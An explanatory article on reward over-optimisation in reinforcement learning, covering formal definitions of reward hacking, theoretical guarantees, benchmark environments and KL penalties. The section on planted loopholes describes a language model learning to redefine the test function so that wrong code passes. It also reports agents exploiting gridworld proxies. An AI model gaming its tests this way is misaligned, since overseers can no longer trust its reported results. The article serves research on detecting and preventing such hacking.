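# How well methods against proxy over-optimisation work in reinforcement learning experiments

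## Proxy rewards, true rewards and what a guarantee promises

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function scores what it does, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers use it to build game-playing programs, control simulated traffic and fine-tune raw language models into chat assistants.

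People can seldom write down everything they want from a reinforcement learning system. Instead, they reward something measurable that usually goes along with what they want, a proxy reward, and hope that the true reward, the thing they care about, will follow. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a simulated highway where a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and rewards average speed. The two go together among human drivers, but self-driving cars trained heavily on average speed block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flows freely while the cars on the ramp stand still.

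Researchers have proposed many methods to prevent proxy over-optimisation, and several come with theorems. Whether an experiment supports a theorem depends on exactly how a few terms are defined.

### Policies, returns and distance from the reference

A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent picks its actions, usually a neural network: $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The return of a policy is the reward it collects on average, with later steps counting for less. For a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ (at least 0 and below 1),

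$$J(\pi,R)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the return on the same scale as a single reward. The occupancy measure has the same form, with a count in place of the reward:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big].$$

The occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that the policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. These shares add up to one, and the return is $J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)R(s,a)$. The return is therefore an average of the rewards weighted by these shares, and training can change only the shares.

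Most of the methods start from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that somebody already trusts, such as a model of human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning, and limit how far the trained policy moves away from it. Two measures of that distance recur. The KL divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,\log\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)},$$

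and the chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\left(\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}-1\right).$$

KL and chi-squared divergence are both zero when the two policies behave identically. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old frequency, while chi-squared averages the ratio minus one. If the new policy does something a hundred times as often as the reference did, the term inside the KL average is $\log 100\approx4.6$, and the term inside the chi-squared average is 99. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) defines chi-squared as half of this quantity, so its numbers need doubling before a comparison.

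### One decision, three actions

A task with a single decision is enough to show what can go wrong. Option A stands for a dull answer, B for an ordinary good one, and C for a rare trick that scores higher than it should.

| Action | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.495 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | 3 | −5 |

With only one decision, the occupancy measure is the list of action probabilities. The reference policy's mean proxy reward is $0.495\times1+0.01\times3=0.525$, and its mean true reward is $0.495\times1-0.01\times5=0.445$.

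The correlation $r$ between the two rewards takes one more step. The mean of their product is $0.495-0.15=0.345$, so the covariance is $0.345-0.525\times0.445\approx0.111$. The standard deviations are 0.556 for the proxy and 0.740 for the true reward, and

$$r=\frac{0.111}{0.556\times0.740}\approx0.27.$$

On 99% of what the reference policy does, proxy and true reward agree exactly. Action C alone drags the correlation down from 1.

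The policy with the highest proxy reward always picks C. It scores 3 on the proxy and −5 on the true reward, the worst result available, while always picking B scores 1 on both. The policy that always picks B has a KL divergence of 0.70 from the reference and a chi-squared divergence of 1.02. For the policy that always picks C, these are 4.6 and 99. The divergence for C is therefore six or seven times as large as for B under KL, and nearly a hundred times as large under chi-squared.

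### How true reward rises and then falls

Training moves towards the proxy's optimum gradually, and the true reward often improves along the way before it collapses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements of this for language models, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold reward in those experiments first grew with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, then stalled or fell.

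The three-action problem has the same curve. Multiply each reference probability by $e^{\beta\times\text{proxy}}$, rescale so that the probabilities add up to one, and let the pressure $\beta$ grow:

| Pressure β | Probability of C | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.525 | 0.445 |
| 0.25 | 1.8% | 0.607 | 0.460 |
| 0.45 | 2.9% | 0.681 | 0.445 |
| 1 | 9.8% | 0.954 | 0.167 |
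| 2 | 49% | 1.93 | −2.02 |
| no limit | 100% | 3 | −5 |

At $\beta=0$ the slope of the true reward equals its covariance with the proxy, 0.111. When that covariance is positive, a little optimisation pressure must raise the true reward. As $\beta$ increases, the weight on C grows like $e^{3\beta}$ and the weight on B only like $e^{\beta}$, so C eventually dominates. The true reward rises by a total of 0.015 before it peaks. Over-optimisation, meaning pressure past the peak, begins while C is still chosen less than one time in fifty. In problems with many states, the true reward starts to fall for a geometric reason, which *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains.

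The curve is common but not universal. Karwowski and colleagues trained on pairs of randomly drawn rewards in small artificial environments and saw a drop in 19.3% of their experiments, though that rate depends heavily on how they drew the rewards. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied methods that sample several answers and select one by its proxy score. They found four possible shapes: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and immediate decline. A proxy can also be wrong everywhere and do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant, which still ranks every output correctly.

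In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's accuracy may have declined from the start of training. Between training steps 15 and 45, the proxy rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out items fell from 0.500 to 0.333. Three early checkpoints give only a rough curve, and accuracy could have risen briefly before step 15. If it didn't, the most likely explanation is that the proxy and accuracy were not positively correlated even in the model's starting behaviour.

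### When a fall counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if some policy $\pi$ does better than another policy $\pi'$ under the proxy $\tilde R$ but worse under the true reward $R$, so that $J(\pi,\tilde R)>J(\pi',\tilde R)$ but $J(\pi,R)<J(\pi',R)$. If no such policies exist, the proxy is unhackable, and switching to a policy with higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

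Almost no proxy has this property. Suppose the designer of the three-action problem changes C's proxy reward from 3 to −4. The proxy now ranks the three actions correctly, and always picking B maximises both the proxy return and the true return. But consider two policies. The first picks B half the time, C a tenth of the time and A otherwise. The second picks B a twentieth of the time and A otherwise. The first policy has a proxy return of 0.10 and a true return of 0, while the second has a return of 0.05 on both. The first policy therefore has the higher proxy return but the lower true return, so the repaired proxy is still hackable by this definition.

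Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the general situation. Over all policies that may randomise, an unhackable proxy either gives every policy the same return or orders all policies exactly as the true reward does. This is because return is linear in the occupancy measure, and two linear functions that never rank two policies in opposite orders must have parallel contour lines. The theorem also holds when only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy are considered. Useful unhackable proxies do exist for finite sets of policies if the policies' occupancy measures do not all lie on one line, a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added to the original theorem. This exception does not cover training by gradient descent, which does not search a finite set.

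Nearly every proxy is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, so the definition cannot separate dangerous proxies from serviceable ones. They call it "arguably too strict". It counts behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward as a problem, though an optimiser is unlikely to find such behaviour. They also stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to produce hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues tie the definition to the reference policy instead. A proxy qualifies if it has a positive correlation with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits:

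$$r=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right]>0,$$

where $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy ends with less true reward than the reference policy, $J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)$. The correlation requirement keeps out absurd cases such as a proxy equal to minus the true reward, which nobody would have chosen. It also lets the two rewards differ without limit where the reference policy rarely goes. Older work on robust decision-making had required the error to stay below some constant everywhere, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that realistic proxies break such a limit.

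The original three-action proxy is hackable under this definition, since −5 is below 0.445, and the repaired one is not. The definition also fits the cases people intuitively call hacking. In all five environments Laidlaw and colleagues tried, proxy and true reward correlated under the reference policy, and training on the proxy alone pushed the true reward below the reference level. The true reward fell from −2.28 to −57.38 (in thousands) in the highway environment, and from 16.37 to 9.16 for a language model. Later work, including *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), has adopted the definition.

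It has two weaknesses. Any $r$ above zero satisfies it, however small, and how a trained policy is judged depends on how good the reference is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, instead set the threshold for harm at the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. By that standard, a policy can fall short of an excellent reference and still do good. A robot that knocks over a vase has done harm but has not caused a catastrophe, and a single threshold cannot distinguish the two, so they add a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences.

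Papers also define reward hacking differently. Khalaf and colleagues use the term as soon as the true reward falls from its peak, which happens at about $\beta=0.25$ in the table of pressures. Laidlaw and colleagues use it only when the true reward drops below the reference policy's, which happens after $\beta=0.45$. Between those values there is over-optimisation, but no reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

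### Three kinds of guarantee

A guarantee is a theorem that bounds the true reward of the trained policy even though training does not use the true reward. The theorems behind the main methods differ in what they bound.

The most modest guarantee is that true reward will not fall below the reference policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this by showing that the gain in true reward is at least the gain in proxy reward minus a penalty that grows with the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. This lower bound is zero for the reference policy itself, so its maximum over all policies is zero or more. But Laidlaw and colleagues also construct problems in which some policy improves both rewards and the bound is not positive for any policy.

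A worst-case guarantee covers a set of possible true rewards. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function with a fixed mean and standard deviation that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy, and look for the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set. In the three-action problem, the set has two members. One is the actual true reward (0, 1, −5), and the other gives roughly 0.51 to A, 0.23 to B and 7.67 to C. The correlation alone doesn't determine whether C is very bad or very good, so a worst-case method has to allow for C being very bad. Since the reference policy earns 0.445 under both rewards, the exact worst-case optimum cannot do worse than the reference as long as the true reward belongs to the set. Karwowski and colleagues define their set by a maximum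 angle between the proxy and true rewards, and use the worst case within it to decide when to stop training.

The third sort of guarantee bounds regret, the shortfall in true reward against some comparison policy $\pi^*$, and the bound shrinks as data accumulate. Huang and colleagues prove that after $n$ preference comparisons their method returns a policy $\hat\pi$ with

$$J(\pi^*,R)-J(\hat\pi,R)\;\lesssim\;V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

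with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the user tunes the method for that comparison policy. Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, $R_{\max}$ is the range of the true reward, $V_{\max}$ limits the rewards that the candidate policies imply, and the sign $\lesssim$ hides a constant. The coverage coefficient $C$ equals one plus the chi-squared divergence of $\pi^*$ from the reference. For "always B" it is about 2, and for "always C" it is 100, so competing with "always C" takes some fifty times as many comparisons. The exponential factor is less friendly. True rewards between −5 and 1 have a range of 6, and $e^{12}$ is about 163,000. Huang and colleagues regard this dependence as intrinsic to the standard model of preferences.

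| Guarantee | What someone must know or assume | What the optimiser must find | Where the policy may go |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fall below the reference | A value of $r$ no higher than the real one | A policy whose bound is at least zero; the exact optimum always qualifies | Only where the reference policy goes |
| Best worst-case result | $r$, or a limit on the angle between the rewards | The exact max-min policy; for early stopping, only a safe stopping point | For the version based on $r$, only where the reference policy goes |
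| Bounded regret | Preferences that follow the true reward through the standard model; a limit on implied rewards | The exact best fit, from a set of policies that contains the ideal one | Anywhere the reference has positive probability, at a cost in data |

The requirement that $r$ be known is hard to meet because $r$ depends on the true reward. Suppose the designers of the three-action problem draw 100 actions from the reference policy and pay experts to score them. With probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, the sample contains no C. Proxy and true reward then match perfectly in the sample, so the estimate of $r$ is 1, the prescribed penalty is zero, and the method picks C every time. Similarly, Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if the angle used in their stopping rule is too small, the rule may do no better in the worst case than naive optimisation.

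Regret bounds avoid $r$ by assuming that the proxy's errors come from limited data, so they do not cover the hand-written proxy on the highway. Even where the assumption holds, more data may help only a little. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the achievable gain grows at most like $\sqrt{\min(\log M,K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget. When they raised $M$ from 600 to 300,000, $\sqrt{\log M}$ grew by a factor of only 1.4. The peaks they measured closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, though $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy model.

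Neural networks cannot be optimised exactly. If the policy that training returns has a negative lower bound, the theorem does not show whether its true reward rose or fell. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest checking the bound after training, but this again requires $r$, as well as an estimate of the divergence.

Suppose the reference policy never picked C, leaving it unvisited. The correlation would then be 1 whatever C's true reward was, and the no-fall theorem would apply only to policies that also never pick C. Liu and colleagues note that the worst plausible reward in such unvisited regions can be arbitrarily low.

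## The test environments and how results are scored

Experimenters can tell whether a method prevents over-optimisation only if they can measure a true reward that the training algorithm has no access to. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small grid-based worlds that meet this condition. The agent trains on a visible reward, while a hidden "performance function" measures how well it does what its designers want. Later experiments with larger simulators and language models also score results with a reward that is hidden during training.

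### Simulators with a hidden true reward

One of the grid worlds is a tomato garden. The agent waters plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every time step. The true reward counts the watered plants, and the proxy counts the plants that look watered to the agent. One cell holds a bucket, which the agent wears on its head when it enters. Every plant then looks watered, so the agent earns the maximum proxy reward by standing still while the garden dries. Laidlaw and colleagues call this cell a sprinkler and place it at the end of a narrow hallway. For a reference policy, they trained an agent on the true reward and then added a 10% chance of a random action to leave room for improvement. A new policy can therefore beat the reference just by dropping the random moves.

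In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) applied the idea to richer simulators, testing nine proxies in four environments: highway traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Laidlaw and colleagues reused the first three and gave each a reference policy trained to imitate existing behaviour.

The traffic simulator is the highway described earlier, with average speed as the proxy and short commutes as the true reward. Pan and colleagues trained policy networks of different sizes on this proxy. Cars controlled by small networks merged from the ramp and slightly slowed the others. Above a certain network size, the controlled cars blocked the ramp instead, which raised the average speed because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change a phase transition, and found one for four of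 their nine proxies. The reference policy imitates the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for human driving.

The pandemic policy observes test results but not the true number of infections. Each day it raises, lowers or keeps the current restrictions, which have five levels. The true reward weighs health, economic and political costs, and the proxy leaves out the political ones. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, larger networks tightened restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because the simulated public resents restrictions when few people are visibly ill. The policy would be a success if judged only on health and the economy, so it is a hack only because of the political term. The reference policy imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and those that governments used during COVID-19.

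In the insulin simulator, the agent reads the glucose monitor of a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes and chooses a dose every five minutes. Laidlaw and colleagues use a standard measure of health risk as the true reward and a proxy that prioritises the cost of insulin. A policy that saves on insulin lets glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Their reference policy imitates a conventional feedback controller tuned by the simulator's designers. Pan and colleagues had set up the rewards the other way round, with health risk as the proxy and the total cost of treatment as the true reward, so "glucose" results from the two papers describe opposite failures. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, larger networks found safer treatment, but it cost more overall, with an emergency visit priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32.

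Only five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as it could while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the game score, which rose with larger networks because they survived longer and passed more checkpoints. Some agents also exploited a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

The traffic proxy, average speed, is a problem for any definition based on correlation. Pan and colleagues found that it correlated negatively with the true reward over 30 simulated runs of a network. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation over the individual states and actions of their human-like reference policy. Both results can be right, because a correlation depends on the policy that generates the data and on whether it is measured across moments or whole runs. Average speed therefore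 qualifies as a proxy under Laidlaw's definition only with a suitable reference policy.

### How far unregularised training falls

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on each proxy with no penalty for diverging from the reference policy. The table gives median true rewards over five runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose. The last column shows how far the true reward fell below the reference policy's, divided by the gain from training on the true reward.

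| Environment | Reference policy | Trained on proxy alone | Trained on true reward | Fall ÷ possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 | 41 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | 1.8 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 | 18 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 | 1.3 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | not run | – |

The size of the traffic figure means little because commute times on the blocked ramp grow for as long as the simulation runs. A longer simulation would give a worse number for the same behaviour. Comparisons with the unregularised policy also make every method look better than it is. In traffic, a method that left the reference policy unchanged would score −2.28 against the unregularised policy's −57.38 without improving anything. The useful comparison is with the reference policy, and in traffic the possible gain over it is only 1.35.

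The score from training on the true reward is a benchmark, but not an upper limit. In the gridworld, a policy trained on the proxy with a chi-squared penalty scored 9.17, while one trained directly on the true reward scored 8.54. PPO, the training algorithm, had evidently not found the best policy for the true reward.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a hacked policy looks different from a trusted one, as many of the methods assume. Their detector measured how far other policies' action probabilities differed from those of a trusted policy. They scored it by the chance that a bad policy would get a higher distance than an acceptable one, which is 50% for guessing. With the average Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL, the chance was 52.7% for the average-speed proxy and 45.2% for the pandemic proxy. A detector based on the spread of distances within a run did better,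 at 71.4% and 88.1%. These figures are rough, since they come from 23 traffic policies and 13 pandemic policies, but they suggest that the average change in action probabilities can miss a serious hack.

### Gold reward models for language models

For a chat assistant, the true reward is what people would prefer, and asking people about every answer during training is too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used their gold reward model as follows:

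1. Experimenters sample pairs of answers from a starting language model, which also serves as the reference policy.
2. The gold model scores both answers in each pair, and the answer with the higher score gets the label "preferred".
3. A smaller network, the proxy, trains on these labels.
4. The experimenters optimise the language model against the proxy, either with PPO or with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.
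5. At intervals, the gold model scores the resulting answers, and the experimenters plot this score against the KL divergence from the reference policy.

The gold model is deliberately much larger than the proxy, to imitate the real situation in which human preferences are too complex for any reward model to capture fully. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies and more training data reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it.

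Real annotators also make mistakes and disagree with each other, so *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) adds a variant with 25% label noise. In the three-action problem, about two of every 100 comparisons between actions drawn from the reference policy involve the rare bad action C. Clean labels would mark C as worse both times, but with 25% noise there is a 44% chance that at least one of the two labels favours C. With 1,000 comparisons, about 20 involve C, and the chance that half or more of them favour it is only 1.4%. Random noise therefore does the most damage when data are scarce. More data can correct for it, but not for errors that annotators share, such as a preference for long answers.

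Laidlaw and colleagues use a looser version of the design. Their policy has 1.4 billion parameters, their proxy 70 million and their gold model 8 billion. They trained the proxy on an existing preference dataset, AlpacaFarm, and describe no step in which the gold model relabels the data. The proxy may therefore disagree with the gold model both because it is small and because it learned from different preferences.

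### Planted loopholes in coding tasks

Programs can be tested automatically, which makes the true reward in coding tasks easier to measure than human preference. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to build coding environments with deliberate loopholes. One open-source environment trains Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems from LeetCode. The model is told in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate its solution, but not that it can overwrite this function by defining its own with the same name. If it does so, it can pass with a wrong solution. The true reward is measured with the full set of original tests.

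Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of its answers. It usually learned to exploit it within 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, 79% of its answers to evaluation problems were wrong solutions that passed only the model's own tests, and another 14% were correct solutions that redefined the test function anyway. Some of the replacement functions returned immediately, and others printed results without checking them. The evaluation used various function names, so the model had not just memorised one name.

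ImpossibleBench, a benchmark from 2025, instead uses unit tests that contradict the task description, so a model can pass only by violating the description. This makes cheating easy to count, but a model might treat the tests as a correction to its instructions. The LeetCode environment avoids this ambiguity because a model can earn full reward by solving the problem correctly.

Experiments in coding environments usually measure how often a model cheats, not whether its true reward falls. A model could redefine the test function in every answer and still solve more problems than it did before training, in which case it would not be reward hacking by Laidlaw's definition.

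The same caution applies to scores that compare visible and hidden rewards. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests agents built on language models in the gridworlds. In one run of the tomato garden, the visible reward was 7.33 and the hidden reward was 3.51. In a world where the agent has to reach a goal without pushing a box into a corner, the visible reward averaged 32.32 and the hidden reward 22.82. Leike and colleagues had set the hidden penalty at 10 points for leaving the box in a corner and 5 for leaving it against a wall. If the new experiments kept those values, the gap of 9.5 means the agents put the box in a corner in nearly every episode. Neither gap shows whether the agents did better or worse than a reference policy.

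### How to read the scores

Mean true reward is the most direct score, and the no-fall guarantee refers to it. Language-model experiments usually plot the gold score against KL divergence, because a single final score depends on when training stopped. The plot shows how high the gold score rises and how far the policy can move before the score falls.

KL measures how far a policy has moved but not in which direction. In the three-action problem, always picking B gives a KL of 0.70 and a true reward of 1. Raising the pressure $\beta$ to about 1.46 gives the same KL, but the resulting policy picks C 23% of the time and has a true reward of −0.55. Two methods at the same KL can therefore have very different true rewards, and a method that reaches a higher KL has not necessarily over-optimised more.

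Other experiments report a win rate. A judge, often another language model, compares answers from the trained policy with answers from the reference policy and picks the better one. Win rates are easy to understand, but they don't measure how much better or worse an answer is. At pressure $\beta=1$, the policy in the three-action problem picks B 66% of the time, A 24% and C 10%. If a perfect judge compares its choices with those of the reference policy and counts ties as half a win, the policy's win rate is 56%. Yet its mean true reward is 0.167, well below the reference policy's 0.445, because its occasional losses are much larger than its frequent wins. Over-optimisation tends to produce rare, large losses like these, so a win rate above 50% does not rule out reward hacking.

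Liu and colleagues score policies by their worst-case return over the set of possible true rewards. To make policies comparable, they give every reward in the set a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, which therefore always scores 0. With $\tilde R$ standardised in the same way, the score is

$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde R]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde R]^2}.$$

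In the three-action problem, $r$ is 0.27. The policy that always picks C rightly scores low, at −7.4. But the policy that always picks B, which is the best policy under the true reward, scores −0.29, which ranks it below the reference policy. One of the two rewards in the set gives B only 0.23, less than the reference policy earns. A low worst-case return means only that the correlation alone cannot rule out harm, so a policy can score low without doing harm. A method trained to maximise this score also has an advantage in comparisons that use it.

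### Whether reward-model benchmarks predict over-optimisation

All these scores require training a policy or sampling from one first. Benchmarks such as RewardBench instead test the reward model on its own, which takes less compute. They give it pairs of answers, one good and one bad, and count how often it scores the good one higher.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, checked whether such tests predict what happens under optimisation. They took 14 reward models used for mathematics and applied best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 1,024 answers per problem, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 5.93. They then fitted one curve to the proxy score and another to the gold score, and defined the degree of over-optimisation as

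$$\gamma=\frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}.$$

Here $f$ is the gold curve, $g$ is the proxy curve, $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $k$ is the end of the measured range. They also computed a version that replaces the gold score with the accuracy of the final answer. Mathematics problems have correct answers, so this version does not depend on a second reward model.

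Scores on a test modelled on RewardBench's mathematics section barely predicted $\gamma$. The $r^2$, the share of the variation that a straight line explains, was between 0.009 and 0.032. This is probably because the good and bad answers were too easy to tell apart. People wrote the good answers, which averaged 219 tokens, while a language model without preference training wrote the bad ones, which tended to be much longer. A reward model could therefore do well or badly on this test by giving higher scores to shorter or longer answers.

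Kim and colleagues tried 16 designs. When they had GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions step by step and took the wrong answers from many models, $r^2$ rose to between 0.60 and 0.82. It rose to between 0.84 and 0.94 when they compared three good answers with three bad ones, all from various models, and required every good answer to outscore every bad one. Using stylistic variations of a single answer helped much less.

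The difference between the weakest and strongest designs is convincing, but smaller differences are not. With only 14 reward models, an $r^2$ below about 0.28 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the best designs are far above that. Kim and colleagues report that a design with an $r^2$ near 0.9 for $\gamma$ reached only 0.74 for performance after PPO, while another design reached 0.83. They compare this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, but 14 data points are too few to support that comparison. The tests and $\gamma$ also used problems from the same collection, which probably raised the correlations.

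The measure $\gamma$ captures any gap between the proxy and gold score curves, even when the gold score doesn't fall. For example, if the proxy score rose twice as fast as the gold score and neither ever fell, $\gamma$ would be 1. It still predicted performance after PPO with an $r^2$ above 0.7. Computing $\gamma$ takes more than 500,000 model calls for each reward model, so a substitute that needs far fewer would be useful.

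*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) similarly found that a reward model's accuracy correlated positively but weakly with policy performance, and that reward models with comparable accuracy led to quite different policies. Choosing the reward model with the highest benchmark score therefore gives developers little assurance that it will withstand optimisation.

### Tuning, seeds and gold models that fail

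Laidlaw and colleagues state that they tuned the training settings so that reward hacking would occur without regularisation. This is sensible, because a remedy can only be tested where the failure occurs, but it means their experiments don't measure how common reward hacking is. In other studies, four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies did no harm, and Karwowski and colleagues saw a drop in true reward in fewer than a fifth of their experiments with random rewards.

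A more serious problem is the choice of regularisation coefficient. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with many coefficients and reported the one with the highest median true reward. An engineer who had only the proxy could not select a coefficient this way, and a wrong choice can undo the benefit. In the pandemic simulator, a chi-squared penalty on states and actions gave a true reward of −11.17 at a coefficient of 0.0016, slightly better than the reference policy's −12.26. At half that coefficient, the true reward was −27.16. The headline results therefore show how well a method can do with the right coefficient, and someone who has to guess the coefficient may do worse.

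Picking the best coefficient distorts comparisons between methods less, because every method benefits from it. Outside the language-model task, Laidlaw and colleagues tried seven coefficients for each chi-squared penalty and 13 or 14 for each KL penalty, which gave KL more chances of a lucky result. If all coefficients were equally good and the runs varied normally, the best of seven medians, each taken over five runs, would exceed the typical result by about 0.7 standard deviations, and the best of 14 by about 0.9. The selection slightly favours KL, so it cannot explain a result in which chi-squared does better.

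Most of the results are based on about five runs with different random seeds, and the LeetCode experiments used three. A method that fails in one run out of five on average has a 33% chance of showing no failures in five runs. Medians also hide failures, because two of the five runs can collapse without moving the median much. For one KL penalty in the traffic simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues report a median of −1.34 with a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong. Their language model with a KL penalty had a median win rate of 51.5% against the reference policy, but its worst run won only 11.9%. Leike and colleagues used 20 seeds and then removed the worst quarter of the runs because one of their algorithms was unstable. Removing those runs is reasonable for studying typical behaviour, but it would be a poor way to test a safety method.

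Gold reward models can be hacked too. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could do this with enough optimisation pressure, so they did not train a language model on the gold reward. A rising gold score is therefore good evidence of improvement only while the answers resemble those the gold model can judge. If the proxy and the gold model both overrate long or confident answers, the experiment will record the shared error as an improvement. A win rate from a separate judge helps only if that judge doesn't have the same bias. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring accuracy in mathematics, which has an answer key that open-ended conversation lacks. Their best benchmark design predicted $\gamma$ about equally well whether they computed $\gamma$ from the gold model or from correct answers, which suggests that a gold model can be an adequate substitute in mathematics.

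## The KL penalty used in training language models

The usual protection against over-optimisation in RLHF is a penalty on the KL divergence from the reference policy. The training algorithm looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde R]-\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\tilde R$ is the proxy reward and $\lambda$ is the regularisation coefficient. Most papers write the coefficient as $\beta$, but here $\beta$ already stands for optimisation pressure.

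A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the code usually spreads the penalty over the tokens. At each token, it subtracts $\lambda$ times the difference between the log-probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to that token. The reward model's score is added only at the end. The penalties for a whole answer add up to $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the factor by which training has made that answer more likely, so an answer that has become a hundred times as likely loses $4.6\lambda$.

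### The exact optimum

The best policy for this objective has a simple formula:

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\tilde R(a)/\lambda},\qquad Z=\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\tilde R(a)/\lambda}.$$

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this with calculus. Another proof is to solve the formula for $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes $\lambda\log Z-\lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Since the first term is the same for every policy, the objective is largest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

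The penalised optimum is therefore the reweighted policy from the first section, with a pressure of $1/\lambda$. In the three-action problem it behaves as follows:

| Coefficient λ | Probability of C | KL divergence | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98% | 4.45 | 2.97 | −4.90 |
| 0.5 | 49% | 1.75 | 1.93 | −2.02 |
| 1 | 9.8% | 0.24 | 0.954 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 3.3% | 0.046 | 0.701 | 0.437 |
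| 4 | 1.8% | 0.010 | 0.607 | 0.460 |
| no limit | 1.0% | 0 | 0.525 | 0.445 |

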